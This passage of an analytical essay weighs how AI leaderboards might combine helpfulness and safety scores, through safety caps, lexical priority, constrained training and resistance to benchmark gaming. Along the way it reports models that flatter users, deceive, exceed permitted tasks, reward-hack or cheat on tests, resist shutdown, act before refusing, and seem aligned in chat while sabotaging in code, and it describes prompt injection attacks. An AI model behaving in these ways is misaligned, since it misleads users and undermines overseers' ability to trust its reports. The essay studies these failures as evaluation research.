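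The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government agency that rates hospitals from one to five stars, recently added a cap of this kind to its composite score. Hospital IQR Program's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a briefing for hospitals, explains that the score is a weighted average of five groups of measures, with 22% for safety of care. A hospital among the worst quarter for safety could therefore still get five stars by doing well elsewhere. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) calls this an "acute concern" and gives it as a reason for limiting such hospitals to four stars from 2026.

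The cap lowered the ratings of only 15 of 3,203 hospitals, presumably because few hospitals with poor safety scores had done well enough elsewhere to reach five stars. From 2027, CMS will instead take one star from every hospital in the worst quarter for safety, unless it has only one star already. CMS estimated from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered 14 of 2,847 ratings and the deduction 459, according to Mondaq. An operator that announced a safety cap for AI models could likewise make it almost meaningless or quite severe without changing the safety test.

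The Hospital IQR Program confirms that CMS's public comparison site won't show which hospitals have been capped, although anyone willing to do the work can calculate a hospital's safety quartile from the published code and data. A patient who sees four stars therefore can't tell a good all-round hospital from an otherwise excellent one with a safety problem. An AI leaderboard would have little reason to leave its caps unmarked. A reader who sees "second place, capped for safety" learns that model A is very helpful and that it has a safety problem.

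Whether a hospital falls in the worst quarter also depends on how other hospitals score. Some will always be in it, however safe hospitals become, and the officials running the scheme accept that a hospital could improve overall and still lose a star. They defend the rule as a way to keep pressure on all hospitals. On a leaderboard, the same rule would have the problem that min-max scaling has. If A's developer withdrew A, D would have the lowest harmlessness score and could be penalized without having changed. A fixed minimum avoids this because it doesn't depend on other models' scores.

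A safety threshold also needs a rule for missing results. CMS applies the cap only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, to avoid penalizing them on little evidence. If a hospital has no safety measures, CMS calculates its rating from the other groups of measures. That is reasonable for hospitals, which generally can't choose what they report. On a leaderboard, the same rule would treat an untested model better than one that had failed, so a developer could benefit by delaying the test. Arena already marks some scores as preliminary when the votes were collected before a model's public release. An operator could also mark models as preliminary if they haven't taken the safety test, and keep them out of first place until they do.

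### Blocking a release

Developers also set their own thresholds for releasing a model. Two decisions by OpenAI show the difference between weighing a concern against users' approval and treating it as a reason to stop.

In spring 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. People who tried it in controlled comparisons liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it, later calling the launch "the wrong call". According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour would in future block a launch, as other safety risks do.

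A safety threshold can catch only the faults that are tested for. It would not have been enough by itself to catch the sycophancy in OpenAI's model, because OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. An ordinary harmlessness test would probably have missed the problem too, since a model can flatter users in response to innocent prompts.

The second decision went the other way. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety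 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. If OpenAI had simply added up the gains and losses, the improvement might have been enough to justify a release.

This looks like a gate, but perhaps not a pure one, because Jain also told reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. A more persistent agent may also be more inclined to push past its limits, and someone at OpenAI has to decide how much of that is acceptable. In her quoted remarks, Jain describes the bar but gives no number that an outsider could check.

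A hard yes-or-no rule is also easier to justify for a company releasing models, such as OpenAI, than for a leaderboard such as Arena. The company has to release a model or hold it back, while the leaderboard can lower the model's place, attach a warning or publish a second score. A hard rule might still be justified for models so dangerous that the leaderboard's operator doesn't want to advertise them at all.

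Arena's list already depends on these company decisions, because a model its developer never releases can't qualify. A cautious developer may lose a place in the ranking by holding a model back, while a competitor with lower standards releases a similar model and gets the votes. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. A published minimum on a leaderboard would at least apply the same standard to every developer, though only after people could already use the models.

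## Should safety always come first in the ranking?

Under lexical priority, an operator ranks models by harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with second letters mattering only when the first letters match. The philosopher John Rawls (1999) gave the classic statement of the idea in *A Theory of Justice*. He put equal basic liberties ahead of his principle for social and economic inequalities, so that no economic gain, however large, could justify a loss of liberty.

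With a safety gate, safety no longer affects a model's rank once the model meets the minimum. Lexical priority always ranks the safer model higher, so it would put C above B even if B were perfectly helpful.

Ranking safety first puts the five invented models in the order E, C, B, D, A. E ranks above C because it gives harmful help on 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts and C does so on 50, even though C leads by 40 points in helpfulness. A program that refused every request would rank above E with a harmlessness score of 1.00, and a more helpful model could overtake it only by also scoring 1.00.

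Rawls wrote that a principle can come first only if it sets definite requirements that people can fulfil, because otherwise the later principles would never apply. He thought equal liberty could meet this condition, but maximizing utility does not, since there is always more utility to pursue. An average harmlessness score looks much more like utility than like liberty, because a model can nearly always be slightly safer. Rawls also conceded that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general, and offered it as an approximation under special conditions.

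Few buyers would always put safety first when choosing a model. Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, notes that lexical preferences don't appear in studies of consumer demand for market goods.

### Why helpfulness drops out

If safety always comes first, helpfulness affects the ranking only when two models have the same safety score, which almost never happens when scores are finely measured. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 5% of harmful prompts in the long run. They would get exactly the same score only about 6% of the time on a test of 500 prompts, and under 2% of the time on a test of 5,000. Otherwise, the model that gets the better safety score by chance ranks higher, even if the other is much more helpful.

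Real scores have the same problem. In Marshall and colleagues' biology test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more of the 398 dangerous questions than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Lexical priority would rank Sonnet higher for that reason alone, even though Opus's answer rate on the benign questions was at least ten percentage points higher.

### Treating small differences as ties

One fix is to ignore small differences in harmlessness. With a tolerance of 0.05, C and E tie on harmlessness, C ranks first because it is more helpful, and the order becomes C, E, B, D, A.

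In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described an employer who uses this rule. The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores aren't perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores are within three points, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Tversky thought the rule especially appealing when the main measure is noisy, as safety scores are.

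But the rule can go round in a circle. Take three more invented models:

| Model (invented) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.87 | 0.80 |

P and Q are 0.04 apart on harmlessness, which counts as a tie, so Q beats P on helpfulness. R beats Q for the same reason. But P and R are 0.08 apart, more than the tolerance, so P beats R on harmlessness.

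Any ranking of P, Q and R breaks the rule for at least one pair. When R is added to a list with Q above P, software will rank R first if it starts comparing from the top of the list and last if it starts from the bottom.

Tversky found the same pattern in people. He selected eight students whose earlier choices suggested they might have cyclical preferences, and asked them to choose repeatedly between gambles. Six of them chose in cycles, yet when he explained the idea of consistent preferences, the students were almost certain that they had them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reconsidered these data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of cyclical preferences is still lacking. That dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't affect the cycle among P, Q and R, which follows from arithmetic.

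Fixed bands remove the cycle. The operator divides the harmlessness scale into bands, ranks higher bands above lower ones, and uses helpfulness within each band. Unfortunately, the width of the bands can then decide the winner:

| Band width, starting from 0 | How the models fall | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Each in its own band | P, Q, R |
| 0.10 | P and Q together, R below | Q, P, R |
| 0.20 | All three together | R, Q, P |

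Bands also make the ranking sensitive to small differences in safety scores near their edges. With bands 0.20 wide, the original five models rank B, C, E, D, A. D ranks below E because it misses the top band by 0.02, although D's helpfulness score is more than twice E's. With bands 0.05 wide, C beats E only because C's safety score of 0.95 is exactly on the edge. One more harmful answer from C would put E first. Each edge acts as a safety gate, and chance can push a model across it.

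### Priority within a single answer

Ties become common if the operator grades individual answers as safe or unsafe instead of comparing averages. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a simple rule of this kind as a baseline for training. If both answers to a prompt are harmless, the more helpful one wins, and otherwise the safer one wins. Helpfulness then decides most comparisons on ordinary requests, because both answers are usually safe.

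Meta used a rougher version in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model to score safety and another to score helpfulness, because a single model might struggle to do both. Training then switched between the two scores:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the safety score became the reward.
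- Otherwise the helpfulness score became the reward.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that the threshold missed would receive a reward based only on helpfulness.

The switch also didn't guarantee that safety came first, because it compared numbers from two different scales. Suppose an unsafe response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, which becomes its reward. If a safe but useless response to the same prompt is rewarded with its helpfulness score of 0.05, the unsafe response ranks higher.

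*SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training AI agents that search the web, avoids this problem when scoring final answers. Unsafe answers get a negative score, and safe answers are scored on helpfulness. As long as helpfulness scores can't be negative, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. OpenAI's safe-completions reward is less strict, since a very helpful answer with a minor violation can score higher than a careful refusal.

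Other successors make the switch more gradual or more general. *Pragma-VL* (2026) has a judge choose among five pairs of weights, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, according to how risky the request is. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that puts one objective ahead of the others, and in some of its settings that objective is safety.

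A leaderboard could apply the safe-first rule to each pair of answers and compute ratings from the wins, but safety would no longer come first in the final ranking, because better answers to ordinary questions could make up for dangerous ones. Suppose 3% of prompts are dangerous. A model that loses every comparison on those prompts but wins 55% of the rest still wins 53% overall, so it ranks above its rival.

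### How a safety limit implies a weight

Researchers can also treat safety as a limit on training, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did in *Safe RLHF*. They had crowdworkers judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses separately. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. This is modest evidence for collecting the two judgments separately, even if an operator later merges them.

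Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. They wanted the most helpful model whose every possible response had a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead. This rule is much weaker, because several very safe responses can offset one very harmful one.

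To enforce the limit, they used a standard technique called the Lagrangian method. With r for reward, c for cost and d for the limit, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to maximize as the average of

r − λ(c − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty per unit of harm. During training, it rises while average harm is above the limit and falls once average harm is below it.

Dai and colleagues compared this moving penalty with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the moving penalty, when GPT-4 judged the responses. Three rounds of Safe RLHF cut the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts from 53% to 2.5%, though the starting model was small and is now very old.

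A limit may sound like a refusal to trade safety for helpfulness, but the multiplier reveals the exchange rate it implies. Suppose a developer can build any model on the curve

helpfulness = 0.5 + √c

where c is now the share of harmful prompts that get harmful help. If an operator sets a limit on c, the best permitted model is the one exactly at the limit. The slope of the curve at that point is λ, the helpfulness gained per unit of extra harm allowed. A weighted average with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness would pick the same model.

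| Limit on harmful help | Helpfulness of the best model | λ | Implied weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 4% | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 0.51 | 50 | 0.02 |

As the limit approaches zero, λ grows without bound and the rule approaches lexical priority. If the limit is so loose that even the most helpful model meets it, λ is zero and safety has no weight at all. (The match between limits and weights depends on the shape of the curve. On a short list of models, a limit can pick a model like F that no weight would.)

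Operators still have a good reason to prefer a limit. If better training methods raise the curve to 0.5 + 1.2√c, an operator who keeps the limit at 4% gets a more helpful model with the same amount of harm. Keeping the implied weight of 0.29 would instead favour a model that gives harmful help on 5.8% of harmful prompts, because each extra bit of harm now adds more helpfulness than before.

Later methods keep the limit but enforce it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response.

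### Which harms deserve priority?

The best argument for giving safety lexical priority is that some harms are too severe and permanent to trade for convenience. If helpfulness has any fixed weight, enough slightly better emails and recipes will outweigh working instructions for a nerve agent. The benefits and the deaths would also fall mostly on different people.

In a related argument, Rawls held that people choosing principles for their society would not gamble with their freedom of religion, because doing so would show that they didn't take their convictions seriously. The political theorist Robert Taylor objected that a very important interest can deserve very high priority without deserving absolute priority, and that people might accept a tiny sacrifice of liberty for a large gain elsewhere. Whitfield (2009) defends Rawls's argument in *The Priority of Liberty*, replying in part that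 absolute priority belongs to the core of a liberty, such as the right to worship, and not to its margins, such as an official's right to display religious symbols at work.

Harmlessness failures also vary in severity, but an average score counts them all equally. Suppose one model fails on 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts, each time by giving usable instructions for chemical weapons, and another fails on 30, each time by telling a crude joke. Lexical priority is meant to protect people from catastrophe, but here it ranks the first model higher, at 0.99 against 0.97, even though that model is more dangerous.

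Safety data often pool harms in this way. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Yuan and colleagues also graded each response from OpenAI's models as either safe or unsafe, on prompts that ranged from biological risks to erotic content and hate speech. The share of safe responses doesn't show how severe the unsafe ones are, although their training reward did account for severity.

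Priority makes more sense for a short list of grave harms. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes treating severe safety risks, privacy, legality, consent and a few other matters as hard or nearly hard constraints in relevant contexts, while helpfulness and style remain softer preferences. Even that list is probably too long for a leaderboard, because laws vary between countries and some breaches of privacy are trivial. An operator could start with help with mass-casualty weapons and perhaps a few similarly grave harms, and combine lesser harms with helpfulness in a composite score. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a similar division in training, setting minimum scores for some objectives and weighting the rest.

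The list would have to name specific acts, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent. If it covered anything that slightly raised the risk of an attack, a good chemistry lesson might count as a failure, and models like E would come first again. With a narrow list, many models could tie with no failures, and helpfulness would decide between them, as Rawls's condition requires. A perfect score still wouldn't prove that a model is safe, since one with no failures on 1,000 random prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

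In this form, lexical priority is almost the same as a gate that allows no grave failures. Both rules rank the passing models in the same order. They differ only in how they treat the models that fail, which a gate removes and lexical priority ranks at the bottom, with the worst last.

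## Does a single number hide trade-offs and invite gaming?

Critics of any rule that produces a single ranking complain that readers can't see how a model earned its place, and they expect developers to try to raise their rank in the easiest way. Both complaints are fair, but they also apply to many rankings that don't merge separate measures. An argument against merging should count only the faults that merging adds.

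### What a total leaves out

Very different models can have the same average, because a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. At equal weights, model A would tie with a much safer model that scored 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, and a reader would need the separate ratings to tell them apart.

Separate ratings don't avoid the same problem within the harmlessness rating. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a preview of an agent safety leaderboard covering 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested every model on each request five times, in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs.

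Two models could both comply in 15% of runs, one by always complying with the same 15% of requests and refusing the rest, and the other by having a 15% chance of complying with any request on each try. Someone who makes each request five times would get help with 15% of requests from the first model and 56% from the second. The real models fell between these extremes. With five tries, the average share of requests that got help rose to 28.8%, and for the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, it rose from 44.2% to 68.3%.

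Many safety rankings are already composites. Artificial Analysis (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December that combines four public tests with one of its own. The index counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones, so a model could presumably get a middling score by refusing too much or too little. An operator who published this index separately from a helpfulness rating would still be publishing a single number that contains a trade-off.

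### Is there one underlying quality to measure?

A single number would lose very little information if models that did well on one safe behaviour also did well on the others. Petrova and Burden (2026) found something close to this in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Their test, which Prolific's Alignment Leaderboard uses, has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy, resisting attempts to break the model's rules, and accepting correction. An AI judge graded 24 models from 1 to 5 on each scenario. When people graded 50 of the same conversations, their average was within one point of the judge's grade 84% of the time.

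Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that varies most from model to model. That sum accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next best for 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first sum would rarely account for more than about 14%. They call the first sum a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

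They caution that the pattern may not be stable, because they had fewer models than behaviours. Developers may also train for all of these behaviours at once, which would make the scores correlate even if the behaviours were largely unrelated.

One behaviour, self-preservation, didn't fit the pattern. Its correlation with the general factor was −0.113, and Petrova and Burden suggest that an agent persistent enough to be useful may also resist shutdown. But with 24 models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero, so the safer reading is that a model's general score doesn't predict its self-preservation. The test's six categories also don't include helpfulness, so the result supports merging safety tests with one another more than merging safety with helpfulness.

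Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety benchmarks from an AI security company, seems to show that a single score could hide which models do best on which risks. iAfrica, a news site, reported on its launch in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task, and cheated in 0.8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on that benchmark. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon.

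The two findings are compatible. The average correlation between two of the behaviours Petrova and Burden measured was 0.54. If the scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will rank in the same order on both behaviours about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the behaviours were unrelated. Nearly a third of pairs would still swap places, which is enough for different models to lead on different behaviours.

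Some models in the tracker also do consistently well or badly across tests. Of three models that Gray Swan reported on in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, GPT-6.2 Sol second best and Gemini 4 Neon worst on each of chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking. Nvidia's open models did badly on both reward hacking and prompt injection. A general score is probably decent for telling safer models from less safe ones but much worse for choosing the best model for a particular job.

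Averaging two safety results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would hide a weakness. The model came second of the 15 on Arena's agent safety leaderboard, complying with harmful requests in only 8.4% of runs. But Fakti.bg reports that attacks on it succeeded 64.7% of the time in Gray Swan's prompt injection test. It is fairly good at refusing a user who asks for something harmful, but poor at ignoring a stranger's instructions hidden in a document. A company that wants an agent to read its customers' emails needs one that can ignore such instructions.

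The way grades are combined into a single number can also hide how badly a model fails. Prolific's list ranks models by pass rate, the share of scenarios graded 4 or 5. In Petrova and Burden's results, Grok 4.1 ranked eighth by pass rate, just ahead of Kimi K2, but would have ranked eleventh by average grade. Its failures were evidently worse than those of models with similar pass rates.

### Why Grok 4.7 does well on one ranking and badly on another

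Grok 4.7's high place on Arena's Alignment Index is hard to reconcile with its cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. A third test, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, seems to support Gray Swan's result. It gives agents hard tasks and leaves a file containing the answer within reach. The previous version, Grok 4.6, cheated 81.5% of the time, more than any other model tested, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report.

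| | Alignment Index | Gray Swan's reward hacking test | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whatever Arena's users asked for | 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks | Hard tasks in ten fields, with an answer file in reach |
| What counts against the agent | Unauthorized actions, false attribution, claiming work it didn't do | Cheating to complete the task | Taking a shortcut such as copying the answer |
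| Result for Grok | Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers | Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs | Grok 4.6 cheated in 81.5% of tests |

The definitions explain part of the conflict. Suppose an agent copies the answer file and tells the user so. It has cheated, but it hasn't lied about its work or disobeyed an instruction, because the Center for AI Safety didn't forbid the agents to use the file. The agent would score badly on CheatBench and might lose nothing on the Alignment Index.

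The tasks probably explain more. Every CheatBench task tempts the agent to cheat, which ordinary work may seldom do. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% of sessions had severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% had severe cases of evading monitoring. These rates are far below those of Grok and several other models in purpose-built tests.

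A combined failure rate can almost hide a large difference in how often models cheat when they rarely get the chance. If one agent cheats 51% of the time when it gets the chance, another cheats 4% of the time, and the chance arises in 1% of real sessions, then the first cheats in about 0.5% of its sessions and the second in 0.04%. If both also commit other failures in 3% of sessions, their total failure rates are 3.5% and 3.0%. With 3,300 sessions each, roughly what Arena had per model, this gap could easily be luck, so the two agents would look equally well aligned even though one is more than twelve times as likely to cheat when it gets the chance.

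Real sessions still show how often people run into a problem, as long as the comparison is fair. Each model in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* ran on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the paper's figures can't be used to rank models. Arena avoids this problem through random assignment.

Test settings may matter too. Arena describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools. In CheatBench, several models ran inside their own developers' harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Gray Swan's overview page lists a single reward hacking rate per model, without the harness or reasoning setting. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction like "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating. The type of task also matters. Claude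 Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of CheatBench's game tasks and in all of its tests of report writing and knowledge.

Grok's results therefore don't show that either organization made a mistake, but they suggest that the choice of safety test matters at least as much as its weight. If an operator scored each model by the share of Gray Swan's runs without cheating and gave that score 25% of a composite, the safety score alone would put Grok 4.7 about 12 points out of 100 behind Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. If the operator used the Alignment Index instead, the safety score would put Grok close to the top.

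### Does a composite count capability twice?

As Petrova and Burden recount, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to get a model to repeat falsehoods. A model with more factual knowledge will repeat fewer of them even if it is no more honest than before.

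Newer results are mixed. Petrova and Burden compared their general alignment factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The two had a correlation of 0.72 across the 19 models with both scores, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in alignment. They also cite MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Its designers found that honesty did not correlate with general capability. Ren and colleagues had already found a negative correlation with capability on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games.

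Suppose safety scores have a correlation of 0.72 with capability, helpfulness tracks capability exactly, and an operator puts both scores on the same scale with equal weights. Capability would then account for 86% of the variation in the total. The part of safety that capability doesn't predict would account for only 14%, though the operator could truthfully describe the rating as half safety. Here too, the effective weight differs from the nominal weight. Raising safety's nominal weight can't fully fix this, because capability would account for more than half of the variation even in a rating based on the safety score alone.

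Whether a correlation between capability and safety scores is a fault depends on its cause. More capable models may be better at recognizing dangerous requests, in which case they deserve their higher safety scores. The richest developers may also spend the most on both capability and safety. Neither cause would make the safety scores inaccurate. But on TruthfulQA, a model can gain points for knowledge that the helpfulness score has probably already rewarded.

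When a safety test's results mostly repeat the helpfulness ranking, merging the two scores counts the same thing twice. Keeping them separate avoids the double counting, but the "safety" list would still be a mislabeled capability list. Hidden trade-offs are less of a worry in this case, because if helpful models are usually the safer ones, few will have the lopsided profiles that a total conceals. An operator can check for both problems on its own data before combining anything, and can leave out any safety test that mostly repeats the helpfulness ranking.

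### Buying the cheapest points

A developer who wants a higher composite rating will compare how much work an extra point takes on each measure. Suppose a point of helpfulness takes five times as much work as a point of harmlessness. Working on harmlessness then raises the rating faster unless helpfulness has more than 83% of the weight. This is welcome if the easier points come from a safer model, because getting developers to work on safety is a large part of the case for merging.

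A combined rating is open to gaming if a developer can raise the harmlessness score without making the model safer. HarmBench's 400 harmful requests are public, and so are four of the five tests in Artificial Analysis' Safety Index. A developer could train a model to refuse those requests and close variations on them, with little effect on its other answers.

With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, C has the highest combined score of the five invented models, at 0.825. If D's developer trained it on the test prompts and raised its measured harmlessness from 0.78 to 0.90, D would take first place with 0.84. If the two ratings were listed separately, the same training would move D from fourth to third for harmlessness and leave it third for helpfulness.

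The trick works on both designs, but it is more effective when the scores are merged, because points from the weaker test count in full towards the ranking that people quote. It also works with helpfulness. B, just behind C, could pass it by gaining 0.02 on helpfulness, perhaps by flattering users a little more, with no change in its safety. Under a safety gate with a minimum of 0.75, D would gain nothing from the extra harmlessness, though the developer of a model just below the minimum would still have a reason to use the trick.

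Research at Anthropic suggests that training can improve a model's behaviour where people check it without improving it elsewhere. Researchers there taught a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it went on to deceive and sabotage in ways they hadn't taught it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that standard training on human feedback then made the model look aligned in chat but left it misaligned when programming. Its score on a harmlessness test made up of chat questions would have improved despite the remaining problem in its programming work. This was an experiment, so it shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is.

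Refusals can also mislead because an agent may act before it refuses. 凤凰网 reports that this happened in 29.5% of cases in Arena's agent safety test. A scorer that looked only for refusal wording would have marked those agents safe. Arena had another set of models judge whether the agent had helped, which costs more but is harder to fool.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known accusation of leaderboard gaming concerns Chatbot Arena, a ranking that includes no safety score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

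Testing many versions and reporting the best score raises the result even when all the versions are equally good. If each version's rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. On a list as tightly packed as Arena's chat ranking, 20 extra points could move a model up many places. New votes would gradually remove this lucky gain, but not an advantage that came from choosing the version whose manner voters liked best.

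The site's operators disputed the study, replying that any developer was welcome to submit models for testing and that a developer who submits more isn't treating the others unfairly. That answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical one, since picking the best of 27 biases the score whether or not rivals could have done the same. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that investors were by then judging billions of dollars of spending by these scores.

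The operators had already conceded a related problem that month. The version of Llama 4 that did well on the site was an experimental one that Meta had customized to please voters, not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that its reading of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They released more than 2,000 of the votes for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update their rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that the released model "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

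Arena's current rule about changed versions addresses developers releasing a different version from the one tested, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from testing many versions and releasing the one voters preferred.

A merged rating would have the same weakness, and developers would use it to look for the version with the best total. But the episode is poor evidence against merging, because Meta did this on a plain preference ranking. Including a harmlessness score might even have reduced the appeal of a version tuned only to please voters, if the tuning made it less safe.

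### Published parts and hidden questions

An operator can publish a composite together with its parts. Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* lists each model's pass rate and score alongside a "Weak Spot" column. That column would have been informative even for the leader in Petrova and Burden's results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to attack. Robustness was the weakest category for Claude and 13 other models.

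This is a good answer to the complaint about hidden trade-offs, at least for readers who look beyond the rank, but it does much less to prevent gaming. If D's developer had trained on the test prompts, the parts would include a harmlessness score of 0.90 with no sign that it was inflated, and D would still rank first.

Secret questions help more against gaming. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and Libra-Leaderboard planned to change its questions regularly for the same reason. Both methods work as well for merged ratings as for separate ones. However, outsiders can't check secret questions, and a developer who can submit without limit can still learn from the scores.

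Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of how models respond to warnings, in which models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Surprisingly, the models most inclined to reason about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The study is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that a flawed test can still rank models roughly correctly.

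Testers also have to protect the scoring itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks, drawn from past incidents. It points out that leading models now exploit such flaws spontaneously, so a score can be wrong even if the developer never tried to cheat.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest reward hacking rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but that result may deserve a second look. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists reward hacking among the things users have to worry about, and writes that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one writer's opinion, and he may mean something broader by "reward hacking" than Gray Swan does. An operator could investigate by having people regrade a random sample of the runs that an AI judge had passed.

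A merged rating needs protections against gaming more than a separate safety list does, because a safety score that doesn't reflect real safety can raise a model's position in the ranking that most people quote. One precaution would be to publish the results of public tests but count only hidden tests towards the total.

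## Are separate safety rankings ignored?

An operator could avoid most of this trouble by publishing safety scores on a separate page from the main ranking. People who want to merge the two reply that hardly anyone would open that page. They argue that buyers, journalists and developers follow the headline rating, so a separate safety table changes nothing, however good its tests are.

The blogger fargento made a similar complaint in *The missing column* in May 2026. The leading companies release new models with much the same table of benchmarks, and a buyer can't tell from it whether the model is likely to lie or cheat. Researchers have built tests for this, but fargento could find no standard alignment number for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main table in Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 compared the model with rivals from OpenAI and Google on tasks such as coding.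 The alignment chart came further down and covered only Anthropic's own models.

If a prominent alignment number existed, fargento predicts, people would ask about it, researchers would build better versions, and companies would compete on it. Even a crude number would do at first, in fargento's view, such as an average of the tests of unwanted behaviour with an asterisk and a link to the breakdown. fargento concedes that a gamed alignment test is worse than a gamed coding test, because it makes an unsafe model look safe, but thinks a public number that outsiders can check is still better than private claims.

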